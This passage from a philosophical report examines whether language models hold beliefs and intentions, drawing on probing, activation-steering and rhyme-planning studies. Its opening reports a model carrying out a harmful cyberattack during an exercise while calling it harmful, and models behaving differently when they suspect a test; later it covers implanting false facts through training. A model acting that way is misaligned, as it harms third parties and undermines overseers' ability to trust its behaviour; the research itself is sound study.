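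The model held back in 22 of the 25 runs in which the summary told it not to attack, so it clearly could use information from the summary to change course. Facts about who would get hurt changed its answers but not its actions, whereas an explicit prohibition usually changed its actions too. The replays therefore support ascribing to the model a strong goal of finishing the task, limited by fairly effective respect for explicit rules, with little or no concern about harm in that setting. They give much weaker support for ascribing a belief about harm. Anthropic describes separate incidents with its models in similar terms, citing both biased reasoning about whether they were on the real internet, which is a fault in belief, and recklessness in pursuit of a task, which is a fault in desire.

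All this evidence comes from cybersecurity exercises, and much of it relies on what the models themselves wrote, which may not reflect what caused their behaviour. Later Claude models attacked less often, but they also reasoned more often that they might be in a test of their conduct, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say whether the improvement would carry over to real use. For an interpretationist, though, if a model behaves differently when it concludes that it is being tested, that would be some evidence of belief, because the easiest way to predict what the model will do is to ask whether it believes it is in a test.

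### What would hold the beliefs and desires

This report has so far discussed what "the model" believes or wants, but "the model" could refer to several things. It could mean the weights, a file that does nothing until a computer runs it. It could mean a running copy, which may serve many users at once, and different machines may handle successive turns of one conversation. It could also mean a character, and a conversation may present one or several. Chalmers holds that a thread of conversational memory, rather than a particular machine, unifies the virtual speaker of a conversation.

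No single candidate best meets all four requirements of stability, coherence, updating and choice of means. Wang and colleagues built each ranking from hundreds of separate choices, so if a model has a coherent preference for explaining concepts over giving relationship advice, that preference can't belong to any one conversation. It must belong to the weights or to the default character they produce. But when a model learns during a conversation that a strike has cancelled the evening trains, its weights don't change, so that belief is much better attributed to Chalmers's thread.

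Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs and desires. One of their replies is that each session may produce a different agent, so that one instance wants to win at chess and has no interest in poetry, while another wants to write a poem. This removes conflicts between sessions, but the same reasoning could remove any conflict, since if a model contradicted itself within a session, we could say that a new agent had appeared halfway through. An agent that exists for only one response does too little for us to test whether it has beliefs.

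Their other reply is that the model is a single agent with a constant underlying goal, such as pleasing the user. Its changing answers would then be evidence of insincerity rather than a lack of beliefs. The 20 models' avoidance of unwelcome truths fits this. But we have to be able to predict from the goal which answers a model will give to which users, since almost any answer could please somebody.

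The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2025) doubts that a character is a lasting entity with a mind, because several language models may help to produce it within one conversation. Keeling and Street, who defend the view that characters have minds, disagree. One could investigate this by switching models halfway through a task. If the new model continues the same plan, keeps to what the user said earlier and gives up the plan for the same reasons, then a goal ascribed to the character predicts its behaviour across the switch, while a goal ascribed to either model's weights predicts only part of that behaviour. If the new model fails to continue the plan, the character depended on the first model more than one would expect from its memory.

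The replays of the July incident are a difficult case for the thread view. From the same summary, one continuation answered questions and another carried on with the task, so no single continuation both called the act harmful and did it. Strictly speaking, two threads with a common past disagreed. But the single thread before the split was already disposed to call the act harmful if asked and to do it if left alone, so if beliefs are dispositions, the inconsistency was already there. The researchers had also rewritten part of that thread's memory by editing its summary. If the thread holds the beliefs, the harness partly determines them, because it controls what the agent remembers of its own work.

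## Evidence from reading and altering internal states: facts and beliefs

The replays of the July incident did not settle whether any belief about harm influenced Mythos 5 while it carried out the attack. Behaviour alone may not settle such a question, but researchers can record the numbers inside a network, alter some of them and see what changes. The method is easiest to understand with a simple fact, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural.

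### Singular or plural

"The author that the teachers admire is happy" needs a singular verb because "author" is singular, even though the plural "teachers" is closer to the verb. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. If someone hides the verb, BERT usually gives "is" a higher probability than "are", so it presumably stores the subject's number somewhere. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, looked for it with a method that works roughly like this:

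1. Train a probe. Hao and Linzen collected 4,000 activation vectors, each with 768 numbers, from sentences with singular and plural subjects. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights until, for example, singular subjects give totals above zero and plural ones give totals below zero.
2. Test the probe on new sentences. With 768 weights to adjust, it might fit its training examples by luck.
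3. Alter the activations. The probe's weights define a direction, and a vector's position along it indicates singular or plural. Hao and Linzen found eight such directions and moved vectors to the opposite side.
4. See whether the verb changes.

If λ is a vector's position along one of these directions, its new position is

λ′ = λ − αλ = (1 − α)λ

With α = 1, the new position is zero, which erases the information, so BERT would choose the right verb only by chance, about half the time. With α = 2, the vector moves to its mirror image. Hao and Linzen got the largest effects with α = 5, which moves a vector from 3 to −12. If BERT relies on these directions, it should then get most verbs wrong. Changing every word's vector in the eighth layer raised BERT's error rate from 8.3% to 84.6%.

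This strong push does not seem to have simply damaged the network. When Hao and Linzen made the same change to words other than nouns and verbs, BERT predicted those words as well as before. Moving those words' vectors along eight random directions instead made its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts, about 53 times as high.

If BERT has a state that stands for the subject's number, some of its errors should occur because that state has the wrong value. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) tested this in an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes one word at a time and carries a memory forward. The best probe identified the right number 91% of the time in sentences where the network predicted the right verb, but only 65% where it predicted the wrong one. Some sentences had a misleading noun between subject and verb, like "teachers" in the example above.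 When the network went on to predict the wrong verb in these sentences, the probes did worse than chance just after that noun, as one would expect if the network had switched to the noun's number.

The researchers then shifted the activations just after the subject towards the correct number, and the network's accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4%. This is good evidence that a wrong stored value had caused some of the errors, though it isn't a way to build a better model, because the researchers had to know the right answer.

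### Why decoding proves little

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property: the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern can be wrong. In one of her examples, a model rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that the model took "waltzes" for a verb, which makes sense only if something inside the model can misrepresent a word.

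A successful probe establishes only that the information is present, which is a very weak result. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that no calculation on a sentence can add information about its grammar. If the calculation also loses nothing, which is a mild assumption for models like BERT, then BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about the grammar as the sentence itself. Similarly, a list of the moves in a chess game contains the final position, even if nobody has worked it out. A powerful enough probe could work out the position from the list, but its success would be evidence about what the probe can do.

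Researchers therefore often use simple probes, compare trained networks with untrained ones, and alter activations to test whether the network uses the information the probe found. Yetman doesn't require that a representation can be wrong. He argues that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success at a particular task, and that pointing to a misrepresentation does not by itself explain a failure. But it is hard to drop this requirement for beliefs.

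### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, applied these methods to something more like a picture of the world. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. The researchers trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only lists of the squares played, such as E3 or F4, without the rules, the board or any information about which squares are neighbours.

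In new games, Othello-GPT's preferred next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. To check that it had not memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to identify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares. A probe with an extra layer misclassified only 1.7%, but the same kind of probe misclassified about 26% when used on an untrained network. So most of the probe's success comes from the network's training rather than the power of the probe.

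To test whether the network uses this board, they chose one square to change, for instance from white to black, and adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched the altered board. They had to repeat the adjustment in several layers, because later layers partly restored the original board. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting missed legal moves and predicted illegal moves as errors. Across 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions.

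In another 1,000 cases, the altered board could not occur in any legal game, and there were only 0.06 errors per position. Memorised games can't explain this, because no legal game contains such a board.

Linear probes had failed because researchers had labelled the discs by colour instead of by whether they belonged to the player about to move. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe identified about 75% of squares correctly when they labelled the discs "black" and "white", but up to 99.6% when they labelled them "mine" and "yours". The rules are the same for both players, so a network that stores discs this way can use the same calculation on every turn. A linear probe can't convert "mine" into "black", because "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next. With the right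 labels, Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc by adding a single vector in each layer, which left 0.10 errors per position.

They also found that the network's internal representation of the board does not account for everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network often found the legal moves in an earlier layer than the first one where a probe could read the whole board correctly. There may be a shortcut for finding legal moves when few squares are empty. But altering the board representation still changed the predicted moves late in the game, so the network was still using it.

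Studies of other networks have found similar results. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board, with very similar internal features. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes to read the approximate locations of places and dates of events from a language model's activations. This result and Shai and colleagues' finding about hidden random processes rest mainly on decoding, so they are weaker evidence than the Othello experiments that a network uses the information it encodes.

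### A board, or a patchwork of rules

A probe can show that a network has computed the state of the board without showing how. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, concludes that the network probably combines many separate rules, each about a small part of the board. Under one rule, roughly, if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network treats B4, C4 and D4 as more likely to be the opponent's. This is sometimes wrong, and other rules must correct it. For about 75% of the 1,036 arrangements of discs that make a move legal, a single neuron in one of three middle layers responds almost exclusively to that arrangement or to a group of arrangements that allow the same move.

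The report can't rule out that the network also uses a more compact algorithm. Some readers questioned the contrast between such an algorithm and a patchwork of local rules. A person can replay a game one move at a time, but that can take 60 steps and Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it has to do many computations in parallel. One reader added that an ordinary program for checking legal moves would also look like a long series of local checks to someone who watched only the processor. The patchwork is also very different from Block's lookup table, because each rule applies in a huge number of positions and the rules together give the right answer in games that weren't in the network's training data.

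A patchwork could also produce an inconsistent map. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on driving directions between points in Manhattan. A model received a start and a destination, followed by turns such as "north" or "east". Some models learned from shortest routes, others from shortest routes with random variations in street length, and others from random routes.

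Anyone with a coherent map knows that if two routes lead to the same corner, the same streets are available from there. The researchers scored how well the models respected this. They also sometimes replaced the turn a model chose with a random legal one, as a detour would:

| Training data | Probe identifies the current corner | Score for treating the same corner alike (1 is perfect) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% chance of a detour at each turn |
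|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest routes with variations | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 3% |
| Random routes | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% |

The researchers drew the map that best fitted the routes produced by the model trained on random routes. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Random mistakes can't explain this, since adding them to correct routes at the model's error rate gave a map much closer to the real one.

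A probe can therefore be right 91% of the time even if the model's map is useless after a couple of detours. Checking whether a model makes legal moves is no better a test. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four in which each column holds 1,000 discs. A program that picks columns at random would nearly always make a legal move without keeping track of the board.

These results do not refute the original Othello finding, because the Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on the same kind of test. A version trained on championship games did badly, so varied training data seem to matter a great deal. Ordinary text is arguably more like the championship games, since people don't write at random, although language models learn from far more data. Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about which of three people sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues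 fully determined the seating. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible.

A person who understands a subject can also apply that understanding to new tasks. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets, which it did accurately, and then briefly trained it to predict the forces on them. The force predictions implied a different nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of data. When networks trained on Othello were given new tasks, they tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both.

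In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure with orbits to the network's design. The earlier network divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens with unrelated starting vectors, so it had to learn which positions were close together, and did so only roughly. When Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training, the network learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, its activations came to encode Newtonian forces. So transformers can learn the underlying law, but accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that they have.

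### From representation to belief

Representing a board or a street is not enough for a network to have a belief. To process the sentence "Paris is in Spain", a language model presumably has to represent what the sentence is about, whether or not it treats the sentence as true. To find beliefs, researchers therefore look for an internal difference between statements the model treats as true and statements it merely processes.

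Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like. Suppose researchers find a number inside the travel assistant that is high for some statements and low for others:

- **Accuracy.** The number should be high for true statements and low for false ones, at least on subjects where we would expect the assistant to know the truth.
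- **Coherence.** If it is high for "the last train leaves at 11 pm", it should be low for "there is a train at midnight".
- **Uniformity.** It should work in the same way for trains, chemistry and history.
- **Use.** It should help determine what the assistant says and does.

Accuracy is required, even though beliefs can be false, because researchers need some way to recognise a belief in the first place. Davidson's principle of charity serves a similar purpose. None of the conditions is enough alone. For example, a state could be accurate without the network using it.

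### Probes for truth

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) made an early attempt to find such a state by training a probe on a model's activations for statements labelled true or false. Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) used no labels and looked instead for a feature that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that both methods fail to generalise in very basic ways. For example, a probe trained on affirmative statements did not work on negated ones, so the state it detected was hardly a general representation of truth.

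Later work by Lennart Bürger and colleagues suggests an explanation, which Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe. Bürger and colleagues found two relevant directions instead of one. Along the general direction, true statements are on one side and false ones on the other. Along the polarity-sensitive direction, the sides are reversed for negated statements. With made-up numbers, it works like this:

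| Statement | General direction | Polarity-sensitive direction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Paris is in Spain (false) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Spain (true) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Both directions separate true from false affirmative statements, so a probe trained only on those may add the two. It then separates the first two statements but gives the last two the same score. If the polarity-sensitive numbers were twice as large, it would label the true negated statement false and the false one true. A probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements can isolate the general direction, which Bürger and colleagues found also works for new topics.

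Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2024) found that in large enough models, truth directions carry over from one set of statements to another. When they altered activations along such a direction, the model treated false statements as true and true ones as false. This is better evidence than decoding, but it covers only a narrow use of the direction, in classifying statements as true or false. A belief that a train has left should also affect plans and advice. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence on how models use such representations unclear.

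Friedman and Duede also argue that a "truth" probe may have found a different property, because in most sets of test statements the true ones are also widely believed, sound reasonable and have expert support. Burns's method doesn't avoid the problem, since if most people believe a statement, most people also reject its negation. Othello-GPT gives a practical reason to worry, because "black" and "mine" are closely related concepts and only one of them matched what the network stored. To separate truth from popularity, researchers would need many statements that are popular but false, or true but little known, on subjects where the model could have learned the facts.

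Friedman and Duede also suggest that a truth direction that a model rarely used would be very unlike anything in human mental life. That would count heavily against the model having beliefs on psychofunctionalism, but it matters less on Lewis's theory, because everyday psychology includes no claim about how many directions a brain uses to track truth.

### Facts implanted by training

Another way to study a model's beliefs is to try to give it a new one. Stewart Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted false facts in language models and tested how deeply the models held them. They compared three methods: stating the fact in the prompt, editing particular weights, and training the model further on many artificial documents written as though the fact were true. They then asked three things about each implanted fact:

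- Does the model use it in related tasks, such as rough numerical estimates that depend on it only through several steps of reasoning?
- Does the model stick to it when a user challenges it, or when it examines its own answer critically?
- Do linear probes find that the model represents it in the same way as things it really learned in training?

Prompting and weight editing did not implant facts deeply, but training on documents often did, and those facts behaved much like the model's genuine knowledge. However, implanted facts that contradicted basic knowledge about the world were fragile, and probes could distinguish them from genuine knowledge.

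These tests come much closer to testing what philosophers mean by belief than a single true-or-false question does, because a phrase learned by rote would not help with an estimate several steps away. The fragility of the more outlandish facts may even be evidence of belief, since a person would also find it hard to keep believing a claim that conflicts with nearly everything else they know. Resistance to challenge is an ambiguous sign. Someone who believes that a train leaves at 11 pm should not change their mind because a stranger asks "are you sure?", but should do so if an official notice contradicts them. On Helton's view, a state that survived all evidence would not be a belief.

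### Logging a model's attitudes

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should aim to describe what happens inside AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, because that is the main way we explain people. He calls this propositional interpretability. One of its central challenges is thought logging, or building a system that records an AI system's relevant attitudes over time. A log for the travel assistant might contain the entries "believes that the last train has left", "wants to get the user home" and "believes that taxis are available".

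This is harder than recording which concepts are active, because the log has to include both the attitude and the whole proposition. If the log shows only that "strike" and "train" are active, the assistant might believe that there is a strike, be wondering whether there is one, or be writing a story about one.

A complete log is impossible in practice because a system could have infinitely many attitudes. Anyone who believes there are eight planets arguably also believes there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. According to the news site The Decoder, Chalmers considers partial logs feasible, such as logs of attitudes that are currently active or especially important. He places the project in the tradition of Davidson's radical interpretation. Unlike Davidson's interpreter, someone interpreting a network can also use its weights and activations.

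### Belief and acceptance

Friedman and Duede's main objection is that probes can't distinguish belief from what the philosopher Michael Bratman called acceptance. To accept something is to treat it as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not one believes it. For example, a traveller with a flight to catch may believe that the train will probably be on time but accept that it will be late, and so leave an hour early.

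Inside a network, acceptance can look much like belief. It guides action, it can concern any subject, and a person's acceptances have to fit together to some extent, so acceptance might meet several of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. According to Friedman and Duede, philosophers distinguish the two by what makes them change. Belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. A probe trained to sort statements into true and false doesn't show what would make the detected state change. Some people's beliefs may also be fragmented, with different beliefs active in different situations, and a probe trained in one situation would miss that too.

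Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should start from behaviour and vary the model's standing instructions, the wording of prompts, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it is given. They borrow a comparison from the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues, who doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather, since one has to know that birds fly before asking what feathers contribute to flight.

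The objection is convincing against inferring belief from a probe alone, but less convincing as a reason to put internal evidence second, because researchers can combine probes with varied situations. They could give the travel assistant the same timetable in two conversations and mention in only one that missing the last train would be a disaster. If the internal state for "the train leaves at 11 pm" differs between the conversations, it behaves like acceptance; if it stays the same but changes when the timetable does, it behaves like belief. Friedman and Duede say that designing suitable data for this would be a research project in its own right.

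The same combination could help with the July incident. Researchers could train a probe on material unrelated to cybersecurity to detect whether a model represents a person as real or simulated. They could then apply it in the replays, both while the model answers questions about the maintainer and while it continues the attack. If the probe indicated "real" in both cases, it would be less likely that the model had believed the maintainer was simulated. Researchers would still have to alter that state and see whether the attack stopped, because the information might be present without affecting what the model did.

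## Evidence from reading and altering internal states: plans and intentions

Researchers can look for beliefs by comparing a network's internal states with the facts, because beliefs are true or false. This doesn't work for intentions, which are neither. If the travel assistant intends to order a taxi, no taxi is on its way yet, but some state inside the assistant should lead it to order one. Researchers therefore have to look for states that control what a model does next. Much of the evidence comes from word puzzles and rhyming poems.

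### What an intention has to do

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that an intention is more than a strong desire. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) explains that we weigh our desires against one another, and any of them may or may not affect what we do. An intention settles what we will do, resists reconsideration and limits what else we can plan. In Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's later formal account, an agent keeps an intended goal until it believes that the goal has been achieved, is impossible or no longer matters. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) notes that people sometimes intend things they don't want to do, such as exercise, and that they keep track of whether their attempts succeed.

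Williams's paper *Intention-like representations in language models?*, whose abstract appears on PhilPeople, takes five conditions from this literature. He explains them in an interview, AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?* Suppose Nadia decides on Monday to visit her sister in Leeds on Saturday. Her intention meets the conditions as follows:

- Directive function. The intention's job is to get her to Leeds, not to describe where she is.
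- Reach into the future. The visit is five days away. Other intentions, such as an intention to click one's fingers, concern the next second.
- Abstraction. The intention leaves open which train she takes, or whether she drives.
- Commitment. She has settled the question. She doesn't also intend to be in Paris that day, and she won't reconsider without a good reason.
- Planning. The intention leads her to form others, such as an intention to buy a ticket, and to turn down invitations that would clash.

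Williams then asks how well two kinds of internal state in language models meet these conditions.

### Vectors that set a task

A language model that reads "arrive:depart, small:big, common:" will usually continue with "rare", although the prompt never mentions opposites. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a small number of attention heads, which are single attention operations within a layer, carry the task. The method works roughly like this:

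1. Run the model on many prompts of this kind and record each head's output at the last token.
2. Replace the examples with unrelated pairs, such as "arrive:bitter, small:old", so that nothing in the prompt indicates the task. Then give one head the output it had on a good prompt. If the right answer becomes more likely, that head carries information about the task.
3. Average the output of each such head over the good prompts, and add the averages together.

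The result is a function vector:

v = Σₕ āₕ

Here āₕ is the average output of head h, and the sum runs over the heads that carry information about the task. If researchers give the model only the word "common", with no examples, and add the vector for opposites to its activations, the model produces "rare".

To some extent, these vectors also combine. Todd and colleagues gave models lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". One task was to copy the first country and another was to copy the last. A third was to name the first country's capital, which is Rome. From the vectors for these three tasks they built one for naming the last country's capital, Paris:

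last capital = first capital + last copy − first copy

A function vector resembles an intention because it makes the model perform a general kind of task. But it also resembles an instruction picked up from the prompt, and nothing suggests that the model weighed giving opposites against doing something else. It also doesn't last as Nadia's intention does. In experiments with Qwen3 models, *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that effective function vectors tend to be active only at the colons, where an answer is due. The examples stay in the prompt, so a model can work out the task again when needed.

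### Tracing a plan for a rhyme

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a method called circuit tracing to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. The researchers therefore built a replacement model that uses 30 million "features" in place of neurons. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can recognise, such as a particular word.

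The replacement model keeps the original's attention patterns. For each prompt, the researchers also add correction terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce. They can then trace which features strengthen or weaken which others as the model produces an output. The resulting diagram describes the replacement, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. They test it by suppressing or adding features in Claude itself. The method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes.

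In one example, the researchers asked Claude to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected to find that Claude improvised the line and looked for a rhyme only at the end.

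Altering these features changed the line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude ended the line with "habit" instead. They also added a feature for "green" or "rabbit" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Claude ended the line with the added word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it originally ended the next line with "night", but with "green" added it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot poem, the change worked only when made at the line-break token.

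Claude sometimes used the planted word even when it made little sense, as in a line about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green". In another poem, planting "rabbit" produced a line that ended with "a timid hare". This suggests the feature has something to do with the animal as well as the word, though it is only one line. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the replacement model missed some, or Claude doesn't always plan.

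### Planning in smaller models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, used a simpler method to test 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. They distinguish forward planning, in which the model forms a state that encodes something about a later word, from backward planning, in which the model uses that state to choose the words in between. They call planning implicit if the plan exists only in the activations, and explicit if the model writes it out.

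To change a model's rhyme, researchers averaged its activations at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added 1.5 times the difference at a single token. This reliably changed the rhyme. But most of the models responded clearly only when the researchers altered the activations at the last word of the first line. This is weak evidence of a plan, because a model that chose a rhyme only when it needed one would still use the altered activations at that word.

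The words in the middle of the line are better evidence of planning. One model followed a first line about "sturdy, reddish brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers removed the first line and the word "trick", then had the model complete "And stood for years, enduring every". For all the models, lines cut short in this way led to the original rhyme more often than chance, which would not be expected if the models had chosen the rhyme only at the end of the line. Lines written after the researchers altered a model's internal state led to the new rhyme about as often as unaltered lines led to the original one.

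The same approach worked for answers to questions. When Maar and colleagues shifted a model's internal state from "eye" towards "heart" at the end of a question, the model wrote "an" less often and "a" more often. The article comes before the noun, so the upcoming noun was already affecting the model's output.

In one model, Gemma2 9B, the researchers also found two attention heads that carry much of the rhyme plan. When they set only these heads' outputs to the values the alteration would have produced, they reproduced between 59% and 93% of its effect in four couplets. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they make a difference mainly near the end of the second.

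### Which conditions the models meet

Williams calls his overall result "mixed". He thinks there is fairly strong evidence that both function vectors and the features behind the rhymes can concern the future and have abstract content. According to Friedman and Duede, he counts states as future-directed when they concern output at least ten tokens ahead. Ten tokens is very short compared with Nadia's five days, but it shows that the states don't concern only the next word.

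The abstraction can extend across languages. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude uses many of the same features to produce opposites in English, French and Chinese. When they replaced these features with synonym features taken from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym in whichever language it was using, although the new features needed six times their usual strength. However, the most abstract states may not be the ones that determine what a model does. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson found in *Causality ≠ Invariance* that models have abstract representations of relations such as "opposite", but that these come from different attention heads than function vectors do and don't drive the models' answers.

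Williams also finds fairly strong evidence of planning in the rhyme experiment. A feature for rhyming with "it" activates features for particular words, much as a goal leads a person to think of ways to achieve it. Those words then restrict what can come earlier in the line.

It is less clear whether these states have a directive function. A model produces no text while it reads a prompt, so a function vector active at that stage may only describe the examples. Pretraining raises a similar doubt because it rewards a model for predicting what people wrote. Having "rabbit" active at the line break would help a model predict the next line of a person's poem. When the model writes the line itself, the same forecast helps cause it to write "rabbit". Williams suggests that, if a state's function depends on its history, whether this state has the function of directing output may vary with how developers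 trained the model. Some training involves generating text, and could select for states that direct it.

Researchers could test whether the state is more like a forecast or an intention by writing the first half of the line themselves, in a way that leads away from "rabbit". A forecast should change to fit the new text, whereas a model that intended to end with "rabbit" should try to steer the rest of the line back to that word.

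Williams thinks commitment is the condition the models meet least well. "Rabbit" and "habit" are active together, both affect the line, and on some runs the poem may end with the less likely word. He argues that forming an intention means settling on one option, whereas these states only bias the model towards several. He suspects that this problem is fundamental, because such networks always have many features active at once.

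Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a plan B in mind, and often carry out plan A in a way that leaves plan B open. This is a good reason not to treat every active alternative as a failure of commitment. But someone with a plan B has still chosen plan A, and the rhyme experiment doesn't show a comparable choice between "rabbit" and "habit". The variation between runs matters less, because at a temperature close to zero Claude would write nearly the same line every time, with the same rival features active.

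Commitment may also develop as the model writes. After "His hunger was like a starving", "habit" is an unlikely next word, so by that point the words already written have largely determined how the line ends. The original state at the line break is stable too, because each token's vector depends only on earlier tokens, so nothing Claude writes later can change it. But Bratman meant a different kind of stability. Nadia sticks to her plan because she has no good reason to reconsider, and she would drop it if her sister went abroad.

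### An agent in a grid

A planned rhyme is completed within one line, but an agent may need dozens of actions to reach its goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move one step at a time through grids with walls towards a goal square. The model received the whole grid as text. Its moves got worse as the grids became larger and the walls denser, but rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

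The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. When a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes, the agent picked it up 67% of the time. The stated goal clearly wasn't the only thing guiding the agent, though a person who had learned from other games that keys usually matter might also pick up useless ones.

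Probes recovered a rough map from the agent's activations, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and some of the agent's upcoming moves. According to the lay summary of *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, many moves that looked like poor choices were consistent with a mistaken internal map. This helps distinguish a false belief from a missing goal, because an agent that walks the wrong way when its map misplaces the goal may still be pursuing that goal. However, the probes show only that the moves are consistent with the maps, not that the maps cause the moves.

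The experiment also can't show much about commitment. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, its activations contained more information about the layout and later moves. Afterwards they contained mostly information about the next move. The agent could see the whole grid at every step, so it could have worked out a new route each time instead of keeping to an earlier plan. A better test would open up a second, equally short route halfway through and check whether the agent usually stayed on the first.

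### Whether a model can tell what it meant to write

People can usually tell whether they meant to say something. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether Claude has a similar ability. The researchers inserted the word "bread" as Claude's reply where it made no sense, and in its next turn Claude called the word an accident. When they repeated this but added a vector for "bread" to Claude's activations from before the reply, Claude accepted the word as intentional.

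The visible text before Claude's explanation was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the activations. The researchers conclude that Claude checks its earlier internal states to judge whether it was responsible for a word. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, but the researchers describe such introspective abilities in general as highly unreliable. If the effect is what it seems, it resembles the human ability to check whether an action matches an intention.

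The planted vector may instead have made "bread" seem relevant to the conversation, so that Claude no longer treated it as out of place. Claude could judge the word to be expected without remembering a decision to write it. Even if the planted state was an intention, it did not cause the word, because the researchers had put the word there themselves. A model's claim that it meant to write something may therefore depend on a real internal state and still be wrong about where the words came from.

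Another experiment in the same study helps distinguish representing a word internally from planning to write it. When the researchers told models to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence, the models represented aquariums internally as they wrote.

### How much planning an intention needs

The experiments on rhymes and on "a" and "an" give good evidence that language models form states about later words and use them to choose earlier ones. When researchers altered those states in models from several developers, the output changed as predicted. There is much weaker evidence that models combine such states into a larger system of plans. In Gemma2 9B, the attention heads that carry the rhyme plan contribute little when the model answers questions, so there is no sign there of a shared planning system. These experiments also do not test whether a model avoids adopting conflicting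 plans.

How much this counts against intentions depends on whether all five conditions are necessary. Someone who catches a falling glass does so on purpose, without planning it or thinking ahead. So human intentions seem typically to concern the future and fit into a wider plan, but not every intention has to. People may resist reconsidering their intentions partly because of human limits. Nadia doesn't have time to rethink Saturday every hour, whereas a language model computes its next step afresh for each token.

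Commitment, in the basic sense of settling on one option, is harder to do without, because it distinguishes an intention from a desire. If several options keep competing until a program draws the next token, it would be more accurate to credit the model with inclinations than with intentions. Williams doubts that the question has a simple yes-or-no answer, since a state can have some features of an intention and lack others. *Artificial Artists and their Intentions*, which he co-wrote, is more positive. It argues that at least some generative models may have all three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought necessary for making art.

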